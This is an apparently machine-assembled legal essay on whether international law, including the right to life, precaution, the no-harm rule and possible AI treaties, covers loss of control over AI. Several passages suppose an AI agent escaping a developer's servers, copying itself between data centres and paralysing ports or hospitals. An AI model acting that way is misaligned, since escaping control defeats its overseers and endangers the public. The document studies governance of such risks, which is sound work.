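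The convention's drafting history makes a generous reading harder. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the published drafts and found that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. An earlier feasibility study had favoured general principles because detailed obligations might be premature, deter states from joining and obstruct innovation. Under the reasoning in *Johnston*, a court could not restore protections that the negotiators had deliberately removed.

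Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles on oversight, reliability and risk management can help courts work out what human rights law requires of governments that use or regulate AI. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties in this way. The convention's exclusions don't reduce a party's duties under older human rights treaties, so the right to life may still apply to a research project that the convention excludes.

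The convention does not yet bind anyone because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The United States was among the signatories, but China was not.

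### The right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects every human being's "inherent right to life". The drafters of the 1966 treaty had other dangers in mind. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy notes in a commentary that one short paragraph states the right and the longer ones that follow restrict the death penalty. But applying Article 6 to AI requires less interpretation than applying the ITU Constitution, because "life" keeps the same meaning and only the source of the danger is new.

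The most important guide to Article 6 is *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. Besides refraining from killing people, states must pass laws and take other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. The measures the Committee lists include "continuous supervision" of private bodies such as hospitals and transport companies. A state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies.

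The Committee also applied the article directly to one kind of AI, autonomous weapons. It wrote that states should not develop them and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of showing that a weapon is acceptable on the state that wants it. However, the passage concerns weapons, and a coding agent that escapes from a company's servers is not a weapon in any ordinary sense.

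Applied to loss of control, Article 6 would require a state to supervise AI developers whose systems could foreseeably kill people. The article would clearly be relevant if an agent shut down intensive care units. It would not cover an agent that paralysed a port and only delayed deliveries, because nobody's right to life would be at stake.

More than 170 states are parties to the Covenant. The United States joined in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. General comments do not bind states, but the ICJ said in 2010 that it gives the Committee's interpretations "great weight".

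### From the right to life to a duty to regulate AI

The fullest attempt to turn these materials into a duty to regulate comes from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They are concerned with human extinction, so their argument covers the worst kind of loss of control and not the whole range. It has five steps:

1. AI may cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but it is not zero.
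2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law, not just a rule about the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create and threats that cross borders.
4. Where a threat to life is grave and large in scale but uncertain, that obligation includes precaution.
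5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, without waiting for proof.

The case rests mainly on precaution and the right to life, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Precaution means that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but it doesn't make clear who owes what to whom. The right to life sets out a duty and who is owed it, and there are bodies that can hear complaints, but courts have often limited it to dangers that are close and well established.

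#### Is precaution a general principle?

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. It provides that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states shall not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Treaties on climate change, biodiversity, marine pollution, chemicals and biotechnology contain similar ideas. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

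Druzin and colleagues argue for extending the precautionary principle to AI based on its use in public health and its origins. The Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns", so they think a principle made to protect people from pollution should also protect them from machines. The public health examples support their case, but the argument from origins is weak, since a concern for human beings lies behind most of international law, including parts that have no precautionary rule.

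They also cite serious authority against their own position, mostly in footnotes. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who strongly supports precaution in environmental law, wrote in 2007 that general international law did not extend it beyond that field. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ used precaution as a guide to the care states owe in preventing harm, and did not announce a separate rule for every technology. The claim that precaution is already a general principle covering AI therefore goes further than the courts have.

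There is also disagreement about what the principle does where it applies. Druzin and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- **Precaution requires action.** The 2011 law of the sea opinion comes close to this. It held that states fall short of due diligence if they ignore "plausible indications of potential risks" from seabed mining that they sponsor.
- **Precaution reverses the burden of proof.** Developers would have to prove that their systems were safe before selling them. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, because developers hold most of the information, but concede that it lacks enough international support. The ICJ rejected the same reversal in *Pulp Mills*, under the treaty at issue there.
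- **Precaution permits action.** A government may restrict a product before scientists agree that it is dangerous.

The permissive version of the precautionary principle has the firmest support and would have some practical value. In a 2001 asbestos dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. A government that kept a frontier model off its market could try the same defence if a trading partner complained. But the permissive version does not oblige any government to act.

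The 2011 opinion supports a better argument that existing law covers the risk than the one Druzin and colleagues make. If precaution is part of due diligence, it is enough to show that a state already owes a duty of care and that a careful state would not ignore credible warnings, without showing that precaution is an independent principle of all international law. The right to life is one possible source of that duty.

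#### Does the right to life include precaution?

The traditional test is hard to meet. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), where a teacher obsessed with a pupil killed the boy's father, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person. Strict loss of control would fail this test, because it threatens everyone and no one can predict when it would happen.

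Druzin and colleagues argue that human rights bodies have since changed their approach. Under General Comment 36, a threat does not have to be imminent, and states should pay "due regard to the precautionary approach". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states must act with precaution to protect life from serious and irreversible environmental damage, even without scientific certainty. The European Court of Human Rights has found that states must regulate "dangerous activities" such as waste sites and reservoirs. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, said that a state which ignores the causes of a violation responds too late to prevent it.

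This evidence is good on imminence but weaker on uncertainty. The UN Human Rights Committee mentions precaution only in its paragraph on the environment and climate change. The European cases mostly concern dangers that officials had reason to know about. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), for example, concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, two years after an expert report had warned that this might happen. The science was not in dispute, and officials had failed to act on the warning.

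*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), which Druzin and colleagues also cite, gives their argument little support too. Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee was willing to consider a threat that far away, but its majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It did find violations of their rights to home and family life and to their culture. A government accused of neglecting AI risk would surely argue that it also still had time. One could reply that a sea wall can be built gradually as the water rises, whereas control of an AI system might be lost without such warning.

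#### Does the duty protect people abroad?

Druzin and colleagues think the duty extends to people abroad. They cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities in its territory, and they think this "clearly" extends to AI. General Comment 36 supports their view, since it requires states to regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere.

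This is broader than the traditional view of jurisdiction, under which human rights duties normally extend abroad only where a state controls territory or has power over a person, as when its soldiers hold a prisoner. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the Committee looks instead at control over the person's enjoyment of the right. A state could then owe duties to a hospital patient in a country where it has no presence, if a company on its territory could switch off the hospital.

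The United States rejects this reading. The Covenant obliges a state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the US government has long taken "and" to mean that both conditions must hold. The European Court of Human Rights has also refused to adopt such a broad reading of its own convention. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The Court held that being affected by emissions from the other 32 states did not bring the six within those states' jurisdiction, because otherwise states would be answerable to people practically anywhere in the world. A claim about losing control of AI could meet the same objection, since the people harmed could also be almost anywhere.

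The dispute over jurisdiction makes no difference in the extinction scenario, however. An AI system that killed everyone would kill the host state's own population, and no one denies that a government owes duties to people at home. If the rest of the argument works, the United States would have to regulate the risk of extinction to protect Americans, and everyone else would benefit. The dispute does matter for smaller disasters. If an agent built in California caused deaths only in foreign hospitals, the victims' families would have to win the argument about jurisdiction before any court considered precaution. The no-harm rule would be a better basis for a claim in that case because it was made for damage across borders, although the claim would belong to the families' government rather than to them.

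#### Do the costs defeat the duty?

Critics of precaution think it gives speculative harms too much weight. Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, a law professor, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain, while experts do not agree that the danger exists, so regulators should wait until they know more. Castro and McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, warn that precautionary rules would slow economic growth and social progress.

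The reply in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* depends on a distinction between cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers only to "cost-effective" measures. If two policies would reduce the risk of losing control by the same amount, one for $1 billion and the other for $5 billion, the cheaper one is more cost-effective. Cost-benefit analysis also requires deciding whether the reduction is worth $1 billion, which nobody can do without some estimate of the probability of losing control.

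Druzin and colleagues also draw support from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the critics often cite. Sunstein is famous for arguing that precaution can be paralysing because regulation creates its own risks. But he accepts what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which a large margin of safety makes sense when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. In the 1991 climate negotiations, Vanuatu's ambassador gave small island states' answer to the argument that regulators should wait until they know more: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

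This is a good answer to the demand for proof, but the law still takes the burdens of regulation into account. General Comment 36 requires only reasonable measures that "do not impose disproportionate burdens" on states, so a government could argue that regulation is too burdensome under the same article that is supposed to create the duty. The right to life can also support developing AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect life. A worldwide halt to AI research might delay life-saving medicines. Requirements to test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and keep a working means of shutdown are much easier to defend, because their burdens are small compared with the harm they are meant to prevent.

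#### A duty without a framework

If all five steps are sound, a state must keep assessing the risk and set up laws and institutions to control it. Druzin and colleagues take the details from the European Court's judgment in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides. The state's rules must cover the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The state must also investigate deaths and hold those at fault to account. Druzin and colleagues think that developers who go ahead despite a grave and unpredictable risk should bear more responsibility. States keep some freedom to choose how they meet these duties.

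*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* claims that international law already obliges states to act, but its abstract ends with the statement that "no such framework exists". These claims seem to conflict, especially as the abstract's preceding sentence describes such an obligation as the basic framework itself. The most sensible reading is that the duty exists in general law, but states have not yet built rules or institutions for this particular risk. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later research, and do not say how capable a model must be before a state has to license it or what a developer must show to get the licence.

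Their position therefore supports the coverage view that a rule applies, but it is compatible with the gap view that the rule is not specific enough to follow. A government that accepted every step of the argument would know it had to regulate, but would still have to decide almost everything about how to do so.

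## The case against creating a new legal category

Some supporters of the coverage view are wary of a treaty on dangerous AI, even if states already have a duty to regulate it and have built nothing to carry out that duty. A separate body of law for AI, with its own rules and institutions, could weaken the general law that already applies. Lawyers call this splitting of the law fragmentation. Governments that wrote rules on loss of control today would also be doing so before anyone understands the harms, which lawyers call premature codification. The two objections are independent, because a treaty could cause either problem without the other.

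### How a special rule displaces a general one

During the 20th century, international law divided into specialised fields such as trade law, human rights law and the law of the sea, each with its own treaties and experts, and often its own courts. In 2002 the International Law Commission set up a study group to find out how much trouble this was causing. The group's 42 conclusions make up the Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), and its chairman, Martti Koskenniemi, wrote a longer analysis under the same title. According to a United Nations summary of its work, the Commission only "took note" of the conclusions, so they are guidance and not binding law.

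The conclusions build on an old maxim that special law prevails over general law. The more specific of two rules on the same matter normally takes priority because it usually fits the circumstances better and is often closer to what the states concerned wanted. Treaties can therefore set aside most general law, except for a few fundamental rules such as the bans on genocide and torture. The Commission's examples of such rules do not include the duty to prevent harm to other states, so governments could presumably replace that duty among themselves with something weaker.

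A weak treaty on loss of control of AI could leave its members worse protected than states that refused to sign. Suppose forty states sign a treaty requiring each to "consider appropriate measures" against loss of control, and one of them considers some measures but adopts none. An AI agent then escapes from a developer in its territory and paralyses the ports of another signatory. Under the no-harm rule, the victim could argue that a careful government would have supervised the developer. The host state would answer that the signatories had agreed on a more specific and less demanding rule. It could not make that argument against a state that had refused to sign, because a treaty cannot reduce the rights of states outside it.

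The International Law Commission also limited how far a special rule can displace a general one. The general rule normally remains in force. Lawyers still use it to interpret the special rule, and it applies in full to whatever the special rule leaves out. If two rules can sensibly operate together, a court should apply both. The general law also applies again if the special regime fails, for instance because members persistently ignore it or an essential member withdraws.

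In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties, as the special law on the subject, displaced the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. The court applied both, but thought that a state which complied fully with the treaties would probably be meeting most of its customary duty. A treaty can therefore influence how much care the general duty requires even without displacing it, so a weak AI treaty might lower the standard for everyone.

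### Several treaties, several courts

*Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006) illustrates a different problem with the dispute over the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory at Sellafield in north-west England. Ireland feared that the plant would pollute the Irish Sea and started legal proceedings in 2001. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a regional treaty on pollution in the north-east Atlantic and European Community law all covered the same facts, and each had its own procedure for disputes. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed that even identical rules could produce different results under different treaties, because each treaty has its own context, purpose and history. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken Community law by taking the dispute to a law of the sea tribunal. Ireland withdrew its claim, and no tribunal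 decided whether the plant was polluting the sea unlawfully.

An escaped AI agent could cause a similar dispute over which forum should hear the claims. A government whose ports had stopped working might rely on the no-harm rule, while its telecommunications regulator might turn to the International Telecommunication Union and the families of affected hospital patients might go to a human rights court. A treaty on loss of control would add another forum, unless its drafters gave one forum priority.

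A special treaty can also prevent states from enforcing a more general one in court. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* case (2000), Australia and New Zealand accused Japan of breaching the Convention on the Law of the Sea by overfishing. Japan replied that a 1993 treaty on this species had displaced the convention because it was newer and more specific. The arbitrators rejected that argument and held that a single act can breach several treaties at once. But they declined to hear the case because the 1993 treaty required all sides to consent before a dispute could go to judges. Australia and New Zealand therefore still had rights under the convention but could not have the tribunal enforce them.

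Governments that wanted to avoid being sued over AI might find such a clause attractive. Less would be lost here than in the tuna dispute, though, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in general, and a customary rule has no tribunal of its own.

Putting a rule into a named field of law can also confine it to that field. In the 1980s, the European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in the 1990s it defended the ban before the WTO by citing the precautionary principle. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that precaution might have become customary environmental law, but it was not clear whether it had become general customary law. Koskenniemi points out that labels such as "trade law" and "environmental law" have no clear boundaries, since a rule on shipping oil belongs to both. If states created a field called AI law with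 a strong duty of precaution, a government could later claim that the duty did not apply outside that field, even if the field had no clear boundary.

### Whether silence would amount to permission

In 1921 Germany refused to let the British steamer *Wimbledon* carry munitions bound for Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, and had separate provisions for Germany's other waterways. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, ruled against Germany in 1923. It called the canal provisions "self-contained" and refused to interpret them by analogy with those on other waterways. Instead, it reasoned *a contrario* that because the drafters had dealt with the canal separately, they must have wanted different rules for it.

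A lawyer could use the same method to read a narrow AI treaty as permitting whatever it doesn't regulate. For example, a treaty might require governments to license the public release of frontier models but have no rule on training them or using them inside the company. If a developer then lost control of a model months before release, the host state could argue that the negotiators knew about the danger and chose to regulate release, so they must have meant to leave everything earlier to each government. The Council of Europe's AI convention already provides some support for this argument, because it excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

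This argument is weaker than it looks, because the court in the *Wimbledon* case was comparing provisions within one treaty. Its reasoning does not show that a gap in a treaty cancels a duty under customary law, and the International Law Commission concluded that it does not. If a treaty does not settle a question, lawyers presume that its parties meant custom and general principles to settle it, so the no-harm rule would still apply to training. But evidence of what the negotiators intended can rebut this presumption, and a government accused of breaching the rule would look for such evidence.

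Drafters can deal with most of this problem by adding a clause that preserves general law. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, for example, requires its members to interpret and apply it consistently with the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Commission recommended that such clauses be as clear and specific as possible. An AI treaty could provide that nothing in it reduces a state's customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states, including harm from activities that the treaty does not regulate. This clause would preserve only existing law, so it would have no effect if the no-harm rule does not cover software. A host state might also refuse to accept it, and its lawyers could later cite the refusal.

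### The law on AI has already split

The law on AI is already fragmented, as Villalobos and Maas show in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, so the risk of fragmentation is not a reason to avoid an AI treaty. The instruments they list include recommendations from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and UNESCO, declarations from the AI safety summits, a code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, resolutions of the UN General Assembly, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. Most of these are not binding, and they differ in the countries and risks they cover.

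Villalobos and Maas think that without a global agreement the split could get worse. The United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on the safety of AI models, with obligations light enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, might respond with their own treaty, which would emphasise sharing the benefits of AI and strict measures against its risks. A state that wanted light regulation could then choose between the two treaties. On this view, refusing to negotiate one general treaty is more likely to produce fragmentation than to prevent it.

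Courts can also disagree about what general international law requires when there is no new treaty. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for the conduct of the Nicaraguan contras, a rebel force that it had financed, trained and equipped, because it did not have "effective control" over them. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in the *Tadić* case that "overall control" was enough. Koskenniemi uses the two decisions as an example of such a disagreement, though he notes that some lawyers reconcile them by pointing to the different facts of the cases. Courts could similarly disagree if several of them had to decide what due diligence means for AI.

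The Commission did not regard fragmentation as a mistake. It noted that special rules usually arise because the general ones do not meet a new need, and that lawyers already have techniques for handling the conflicts. When governments debated the study in 2006, Germany's representative said that everyone felt uneasy about fragmentation but found it hard to say exactly what the concern was, according to a United Nations press account. The concern is easier to state for AI, where a weak treaty could lower the standard of care or close off access to a court. Careful drafting can reduce both dangers, so they are a much stronger reason to insist on good clauses than to have no treaty.

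### Rules that go out of date

The risk of codifying the law too early is a more serious objection, because it is harder to fix through drafting. A treaty on loss of control would have to define the term, and the *International AI Safety Report* changed its definition between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The report's editors could make that change quickly, but treaty members would have to negotiate and ratify an amendment. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single, specific AI treaty could lock in the law for decades.

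The title of Crootof's *Jurisprudential space junk*, a chapter on treaties and new technologies, suggests that obsolete treaties, like dead satellites, are left in place. A Hague declaration of 1907 banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" until the close of the next peace conference. The conference never met, so the ban is technically still in force for some states, including the United States. The wording was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, but several major powers never joined, and those that did built bombers anyway.

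Numerical limits go out of date fastest. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That was a reasonable proxy for ability when the law was written around the largest models of 2023. Developers have since found ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, and to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training. The Act's drafters expected something like this and let the European Commission change the figure without new legislation, a power that few treaties give anyone.

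General wording should last longer than specific wording, and some research supports this. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that efforts to remove ambiguity from international rules can make them harder to apply to new technologies. Israel (2014), in *Treaty Stasis*, compares an open-textured treaty to the edges of a jigsaw puzzle. The treaty limits the possible answers to questions its drafters never considered, but states may still have to cooperate to work out the rest.

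General rules can also become outdated, however. Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult before any activity that might harmfully interfere with others in space. As War on the Rocks points out, the drafters assumed that operators would have time to talk, but automated systems now move satellites out of each other's way in a split second. *From 'Space Law' to 'Space Governance'* (2023) goes further and describes the rules for outer space as vague and rapidly becoming obsolete. The ILC's articles on preventing harm, which give other states six months to reply, would likewise be of little use against an AI agent that was copying itself from one data centre to another. Defenders of the coverage view therefore can't assume that a rule will keep working just because its wording is broad.

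Waiting also carries risks. Villalobos and Maas refer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments could still change the course of a new technology but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is too well established to change easily. This loss of influence is the greater worry when losing control of AI might be irreversible, though supporters of the coverage view tend to emphasise the early ignorance.

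### The search for consensus

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* warns that states negotiating a treaty may water down existing legal standards to reach consensus. Treaties need broad agreement, so the most reluctant participant has a great deal of influence over the text. The essay also notes that treaties take a lot of time and political will, and that technology may outpace them.

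Stoyanova found that the Council of Europe's negotiators lowered the level of protection in successive drafts of their AI convention. The same problem would be a particular concern for a treaty on loss of control, which would achieve little without the countries where the leading developers are based. The governments of those countries have the most to lose from strict rules, and they could ask for weak obligations in exchange for joining.

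The essay leaves open the possibility of an AI treaty, which it describes as "not a given", but asks states to work out first how existing law applies, whether it leaves gaps and whether it needs more detail. Its model is the law on cyber operations, where many governments have published their views on how old rules apply, and groups of experts have written manuals. Because a government can revise a published position whenever it likes, this approach avoids most of the dangers of codification but doesn't bind anyone very firmly. If the gaps turned out to be large, the essay's reasoning would favour a treaty.

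### New rules only as an exception

Jovan Kurbalija, director of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy, argues more bluntly against AI-specific law. In Modern Diplomacy's *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (2025), he recalls that the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon almost 4,000 years ago, held a builder responsible if a badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. The law regulated the builder, not his hammer. Kurbalija writes that nobody invented a special law for horses in the 19th century either, and that courts later applied ordinary rules on property, contracts and liability to the internet. He thinks they can do the same for AI, and that governments should invent new AI rules only "exceptionally". According to Digital Watch's *Ancient history can bring clarity to AI regulation and digital diplomacy*, the exceptions would be clear legal gaps, like those that led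 to laws on cybercrime and data protection.

The comparison with the builder can also apply to loss of control. Hammurabi held a builder responsible for what he had done earlier, even though he had no control over the house as it fell down. A developer could likewise be responsible for releasing, or failing to contain, a system that nobody can now control.

Much of the rest of Kurbalija's argument does not carry over to international law. His examples are defamation, faulty cars and discrimination in hiring, in which one national court can order one company to pay, so they are little help in working out what governments owe each other. He dismisses fears of rogue algorithms as a poor basis for policy. He also describes the precautionary principle as acting only when a risk is very likely to happen, which is close to the reverse of what the Rio Declaration provides. He claims that the Chinese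 model DeepSeek, which rivalled much larger systems, proves that legal limits on AI hardware and algorithms are futile, but it shows only that a limit based on computing power can go out of date.

Kurbalija's test is more useful than his conclusion, because it leaves open whether loss of control is one of the exceptional cases. Global Neighbours' *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI* offers some support for the view that it is. The paper finds that most of the popular principles for AI, such as privacy and non-discrimination, amount to demands that people obey laws most countries already have. Human control and transparency are different, because together they could restrict AI development beyond what existing laws require. If so, the general argument that AI needs no new rules is weakest when applied to loss of control.

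### The moon, the weapons talks and the ozone layer

Past treaties on new technology give the objectors some support, though less than they might hope for.

The 1979 Moon Agreement is the best example opponents of a new category have of codifying too early. It declared the moon's natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committed its parties to set up rules for mining them once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states are parties, compared with more than 110 for the Outer Space Treaty, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. In 2020 a US executive order instructed diplomats to object to any attempt to treat the agreement as customary law. A failed treaty can thus weaken general international law by prompting a powerful state to put its objection on record.

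But bad timing explains only part of this. The drafters had left the details of mining for later, as supporters of flexible treaties recommend. Governments and companies objected to the principle that the resources belonged to everyone, and would probably have objected just as strongly once the mining equipment was ready.

Negotiating new international rules can be slow. Governments meeting in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing, in November 2026, to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones. If talks on loss of control began in 2026 and took as long, governments would start drafting rules in about 2039.

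The talks on autonomous weapons also count against relying on existing law alone. By 2019 the participants had agreed that the law protecting people in war applies fully to these weapons. Many of them kept asking for specific rules because they did not think the general ones were clear enough about what a commander or a manufacturer must do.

The ozone treaties show that governments can act on a threat before the science is settled. In March 1985, they signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, although scientists still disagreed about how serious the threat was. The convention required cooperation and "appropriate measures" but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before researchers had firmly established the cause of the hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to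 halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main suspected cause, by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The protocol lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds all of them, so they did not need a new treaty each time the science changed.

Ozone depletion was in some ways an easier problem than AI. Scientists could measure CFCs and their effects, and manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell instead. A government that gave up a powerful kind of AI would worry that a rival had kept it. Still, the Vienna Convention shows that states can make a treaty about a danger before they fully understand it.

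### A framework first and the details later

The ozone agreements are the model for framework conventions. Governments first agree on a treaty that sets goals, general duties and regular meetings, then add detailed protocols as they learn more. Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention for AI. In theory, it would answer both objections by bringing most AI issues under one treaty and postponing the rules that nobody yet knows how to write.

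They are frank about how often the second step comes late:

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap between their entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | About 4 months |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

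Protocols are usually delayed because governments choose a vague framework when they can't agree on anything firmer, and they still can't agree when they sit down to write the protocol. The weapons talks, for example, took place under a 1980 framework convention. Its members had acted quickly in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had brought them into general use. But the framework did not help much when major military powers did not want the rules. Protocols can also bring back the fragmentation that the framework was supposed to prevent, because some states will ratify one protocol and some another. Villalobos and Maas credit Crootof with this point.

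Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention. It would contain detailed obligations where states already agree and list the protocols that its members must negotiate, possibly with deadlines. An institution would verify compliance from the start. Members could also make access to their markets depend on meeting the convention's standards, which would give outsiders a reason to comply.

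Regular meetings might be the most valuable part of a treaty. The expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue, but big hurdles loom* (2026) considers the era of treaty-making "definitely over", but thinks that meetings of a treaty's members can gradually "thicken" their existing obligations. The no-harm rule and the ILC's articles don't provide for such meetings because they aren't treaties. Supporters of the coverage view who want governments to spell out the existing duty might therefore need at least a minimal treaty to give them a forum.

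The hybrid is most open to the charge of premature codification in its detailed obligations. In 2024, Villalobos and Maas suggested that states might prohibit, among other things, highly advanced AI systems capable of "longer-range planning". Two years later, companies were selling agents that plan and carry out long software projects. A ban in those words might have covered these agents, or started years of argument about whether it did. Obligations about government conduct are likely to last longer than those that depend on a model's capabilities. For example, drafters of a duty to warn other states when a system escapes would have to define escape, but they would not have to predict which systems will turn out to be dangerous.

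## The case that loss of control falls through the existing categories

Opponents of a new treaty assume that it could weaken an existing general law on loss of control. Supporters of the gap view doubt that such a law exists. States have special treaties on germs, poison gas, nuclear reactors and satellites, and a large body of law on war, but a civilian AI system that escapes from its developer doesn't fit any of them.

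Calls for legal action became more urgent in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development of their models within nine hours on 12 September. Koh and Walton responded to the companies' warnings four days later in Just Security. Their article, whose title begins "September 12th's Red Alert", calls for urgent regulation.

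Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 leading experts, because official talks had stalled. The group also plans to address AI. Clarifying how old rules apply is the coverage view's method, so Koh's urgency is not evidence that he considers those rules inadequate.

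### Law for actors, risk from systems

In *International Law for a Fragile World* (April 2026), Sayapin, a law professor at KIMEP University in Kazakhstan, makes a much broader argument for a gap. International law, in Sayapin's view, regulates "the wrong object" because it is built around actors, while the risk comes from systems. To find a state responsible, a court normally has to identify something the state did or failed to do and show that it broke a rule. With AI, one company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a customer may run it on rented machines in a different country. The model may then cause harm that none of them chose and that no single decision explains, because it results from how all these parts interact.

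One of Sayapin's examples is the flash crash, in which trading algorithms react to each other and markets collapse within minutes, although nobody intended it. The best-known crash, in May 2010, fits the argument less neatly because US prosecutors later charged a trader, who pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders that he meant to cancel. But economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, which supports Sayapin's point that the person a court can punish may not be the main cause.

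Sayapin discusses AI alongside gene editing and cyberattacks, and does not treat loss of control as a separate risk. The argument extends well to passive loss of control through growing dependence on AI, because there is no identifiable moment when a government should have intervened. It extends less well to an AI agent that copies itself out of its developer's servers. The agent may be unpredictable, but the developer and its servers can be identified, and a government had the power to inspect both. Under the no-harm rule, a court would assess what that government did, so it would not have to trace the agent's reasoning or attribute the agent's acts to the state.

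Sayapin shares the worry that the law comes too late, because automated systems can escalate a crisis before any official has time to consider it. The same worry applies to active loss of control.

### Compensation across borders

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines compensation for people harmed by an AI system from another country. Most liability law does not extend across borders. Tran's simplest case is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one company, it was unclear which country's courts should hear the claim and which country's law should apply. Liability is harder to assign if a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local firm is probably liable, but nobody has settled whether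 the American company is.

If an escaped agent paralysed a port, thousands of businesses could have claims like these. They would have to prove the developer had been careless, using evidence the developer holds, and they might win more than the developer could pay. Private insurance wouldn't solve this, because insurers do best with harms they can foresee and cap.

Tran finds better models in other fields. COVAX, which distributed COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, compensated injured people regardless of fault. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear operators strictly liable, so victims did not have to prove carelessness. Private insurers covered roughly the first $50–65 million of damage, and the federal government covered further damage. Tran hesitates to copy this for AI because taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits.

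That is a fair objection for ordinary AI products. But Tran also suggests that slow government action may be less disastrous after an AI incident than in a pandemic or a financial crisis, which is hard to accept if the system is still spreading. A compensation fund would pay for the harm but would not contain the system. Tran's paper shows that victims lack a reliable route to compensation, but not that the state hosting the developer had no duty to prevent the harm.

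### What triggers the special treaties

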